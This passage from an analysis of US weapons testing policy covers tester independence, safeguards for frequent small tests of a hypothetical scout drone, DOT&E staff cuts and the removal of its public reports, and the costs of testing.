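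A tester can lose independence without being dishonest. Some trials fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the equipment, such as a soldier's broken radio, so testers exclude those trials and repeat them. Suppose a tester has worked with the scout drone's developers since version 1 and has become a little too willing to accept such excuses. In the final test, the tester wrongly excludes one failure in three. A drone with a true success rate of 80% then appears to have a rate of

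0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 86%.

The system's chance of reaching the pass mark of 54 successful searches out of 60 rises from 3% to 23%, although each ruling might look reasonable on its own. The Sergeant York's evaluators disagreed partly over which trials to exclude.

Frequent testing can also mean that no outsider has to approve or reject the system. Suppose five versions of the drone succeed in 9, 9, 10, 9 and 9 of 12 searches. No single result would alarm anybody, and each comes with a list of repairs for the next version. Together they total 46 successes in 60 searches, far short of the 54 required. By then the army may have trained its soldiers and booked the factory without anyone having had to decide whether the drone was good enough.

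Supporters of small tests can reply that the final test is less independent than it seems. The service test agencies are outside the programme office but inside the service that wants the weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers "ultimately answer to the service". The Director is outside the services but can't stop production, and officials rarely cancel a weapon that late. A tester with no formal power may therefore change more by objecting in the first year than a Director would by objecting in the tenth.

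Independent agencies already run early operational assessments, some before engineers complete the critical design review, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Testers can therefore join a program early and remain formally independent. Their independence in practice depends heavily on what they are allowed to see and who can overrule them.

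### Four safeguards

One safeguard is to withhold test data from developers. The DoD manual on testing AI requires this, along with a shared dataset that lets both sides score the model in the same way. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the data, but the programme manager, who has a stake in the result, sets up that role with the test agencies and so helps choose the agent.

Withheld data also become less reliable with reuse. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of the recognition model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and testers score each on the same 300 secret clips. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will typically score about 93% by luck. Developers who keep that version will think they have improved the model.

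Useful feedback uses up the test data faster, because a clip is no longer secret once testers have explained why the drone failed on it. Testers could split the footage from each trial in two. If the drone misses vans under shop awnings, for example, they could give developers half the clips to work with and keep the other half secret to check the fix.

A programme can also use separate teams to advise developers and judge the system. One team works with the developers and suggests repairs, while the other designs the final test and judges the results. The second team needs all the logs but gives no advice on the design. It could also attend some small trials without warning. If developers made two of six trials too easy, an observer who attended two at random would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one easy trial. Separate teams need more staff, and the judges may understand the drone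 less well than the advisers do.

A third protection is to fix the pass marks in advance. For a programme of small tests, officials should also fix the date on which an outsider will decide whether the programme continues, and the rules for excluding a trial. Someone who doesn't know whether the drone found the vehicles can then apply those rules. This would prevent the bias in the earlier example, because they couldn't single out failed trials for exclusion.

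Finally, testers can publish their results, which makes a bad result harder to hide. Publishing is riskier with frequent tests than with a single final one, because an enemy may learn from a report on last month's version about a weakness in the drones now flying. Testers could publish the number of trials, the version tested and whether it met its criteria, and withhold the details of each fault until developers have repaired it.

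### The Director's office since May 2025

All four safeguards need people outside the programme to operate them, and the United States now has fewer of them. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or that no statute required. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year. GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

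| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The cut to 30 posts was 76% from that figure, compared with 66% in GAO's table. Cyber assessment later regained nearly all its posts, but land warfare, which would probably cover a platoon's drone, still had only about a quarter of its original number.

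The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, according to GAO, the list shrank because some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight. The staff cuts therefore explain at most part of the drop.

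The timing still looks abrupt. In August 2025 the department told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list contained 251 programmes. DOT&E removed 94 of them two days later, according to an October 2025 letter from her office. The department said the staff cuts were for efficiency, but the letter cited press reports that they were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system.

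Although the list of programmes is shorter, each remaining official has more to do. The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.7 to 4.7, not counting the front office, the unassigned post, military staff or contractors. If all 173 programmes held six small trials a year, there would be 1,038 trials, or 28 for each of the 37 posts, and officials could attend only a sample of them.

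The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops. They had a reason to defend their office, and GAO reported this as a risk and cited no case of it happening. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But Military Times reports a gap in electronic warfare expertise, which is serious for anyone testing drones against jammers.

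The reorganisation also interrupted access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the data under a support contract, and when work on the contract stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble getting it for about two months. A delay that long is a nuisance for a final test that takes years to plan, but it would leave testers unable to track two versions of a drone with monthly releases.

Oversight is weakest on the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, where frequent testing should be easiest to arrange. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of the programmes on this route, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires of other programmes.

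Congress pushed back in the defence act of December 2025, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The department nevertheless proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. It had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

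There is little evidence that independent testing had been delaying weapons badly, which weakens the case for the cuts. DOT&E (2011) examined 89 problems in 41 case studies and found that testing was not the main cause of the overall delay in any of them. DOT&E was judging its own work, but GAO later reached a broadly similar conclusion. Service officials identified significant disputes with DOT&E in fewer than 10% of the programmes it had overseen since fiscal year 2010. GAO studied ten of these disputes in depth and found that only a few had considerable effects on cost or schedule.

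### The missing reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Amy Henninger, the Director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. The department moved the reports to a network that requires a military access card. It said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

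Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested on 12 August, asking the department to restore the reports and to explain the decision by 26 August. At the end of the month, access to the collection still required a card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

The advocacy group POGO says the removal appears to break two laws. One requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no distribution controls. The other requires the department to post such reports on a public website.

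The department's worry is reasonable in principle. A reader with an AI model needs only minutes to search 25 reports for every mention of a faulty sensor, and several harmless facts may together reveal something useful. But removing the reports gave little protection. POGO found that many of the files were still available on the same website on 17 August to anyone who knew their addresses, and it published its own archive. The department could have left the old reports public and withheld particular details from future ones, though this would have sacrificed some openness.

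Congress, the main audience for the Director's reports, can still receive them. But outside researchers, journalists and taxpayers can no longer easily compare what officials say about a weapon with what testers found. An independent annual summary would also have been one of the few checks on what programmes announce about their own small tests.

### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also has a Responsible AI Division, which writes guidance and is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division doesn't decide whether a weapon passes an operational test, but programmes that test their own AI rely on this kind of guidance.

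In October 2026 GAO reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

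The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Three people can't examine many of those closely, although the military services are responsible for carrying out most of the plan. GAO recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define the council's role and how often it meets. The department also moved the AI office down a level in August 2025, from reporting to the Deputy Secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering.

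### What frequent testing costs

Operational testing is usually a small part of a programme's cost. DOT&E's *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011) reviewed 76 programmes and found that operational testing added an average of 0.65% to the cost of acquisition. Only seven spent more than 1.51%. These figures are 15 years old and mostly describe traditional programmes, so they are a poor guide to the cost of monthly trials.

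Testing tends to take a larger share of a programme's cost when the system is cheap, because a test has some costs however little the equipment is worth. A $1 million test is 0.1% of a $1 billion programme but 10% of a $10 million one. Small drones are among the easiest systems to test often, but their programmes may have the least money for it. Missiles are also expensive to test, because each shot usually destroys one. *How much testing is enough?*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, put testing at about 4% of the cost of one missile programme and less than 1% for a ground combat vehicle.

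A final test also concentrates its costs. DOT&E noted that testing can take a large share of a programme's budget in the year it happens. Small tests would spread the cost over several years, making it easier to afford. They would also be easier to cut, since cancelling one of six trials attracts less attention than cancelling the only one.

Suppose each outing with the scout drone costs $50,000 to set up and each search costs $5,000 (both figures are invented). The year-long schedule described earlier has seven outings, including the first one with a borrowed drone, and 120 scored searches, so it would cost $950,000. One large test with 120 searches would cost $650,000, which is $300,000 less.

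Suppose the drone may need a better camera, and that fitting one after the factory has built 1,000 drones would cost $2,000 per drone, or $2 million in total. The small trials pay for themselves if they raise the chance of discovering the problem before production by more than 15 percentage points. If a permanent test site cut the set-up cost to $10,000, the extra cost would fall to $60,000 and the break-even increase to 3 percentage points. For a warship, six extra outings might cost tens of millions of dollars, so the early trials would have to prevent much more expensive repairs.

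Setting up each test takes time that soldiers could have spent training. If a platoon of 30 spends two days travelling and preparing for each outing, seven outings use 420 soldier-days on set-up alone, compared with 60 for a single test. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, suggested saving money by adding tests to exercises the fleet was already holding. This works best when testers need realistic surroundings more than control over them, since an exercise commander is unlikely to repeat a night attack to give the testers five more searches in the dark.

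Ranges and instruments are scarce as well as expensive, so a programme with enough money for six trials may still have to wait for somewhere to hold them. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its annual report for 2025, DOT&E asked for more open-air range space and for permanent test environments where several unmanned systems can operate together. Those environments need dedicated radio frequencies and instruments to record what happens. DOT&E also asked for simulated ranges for autonomous systems and more staff who understand software and data.

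Testers also need access to the contractor's work. The DoD manual tells test agencies to help write contracts that give them the training data, the trained model and its methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. They should also seek access to the developer's computing environment and its records of software versions. A contractor might hand over one frozen copy for a single test, but frequent tests require continuing access. A government that asks for this access after choosing the contractor will probably pay more, because it can no longer threaten to buy from someone else. It may also wait longer, as Air Force testers have found.

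Better planning can recover some of the money. In a budget document for 2018, the Department of Defense estimated that one of its statistical centres had helped to improve 83 test plans and avoid about $150 million in costs over four years, or about $1.8 million a plan. The department was assessing its own work. The savings also came from better test design, which helps large tests as much as small ones.

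Small tests therefore usually cost more to run for the same number of trials. They can still make the whole programme cheaper if they prevent enough expensive repairs. CNA thought thorough early testing could save money this way, but the Pentagon's accounts make this hard to check. IDA, the institute that manages DOT&E's test data, found only "minimal" progress since 1994 in making testing costs visible, with inconsistent figures between the services and even between programmes in the same service.
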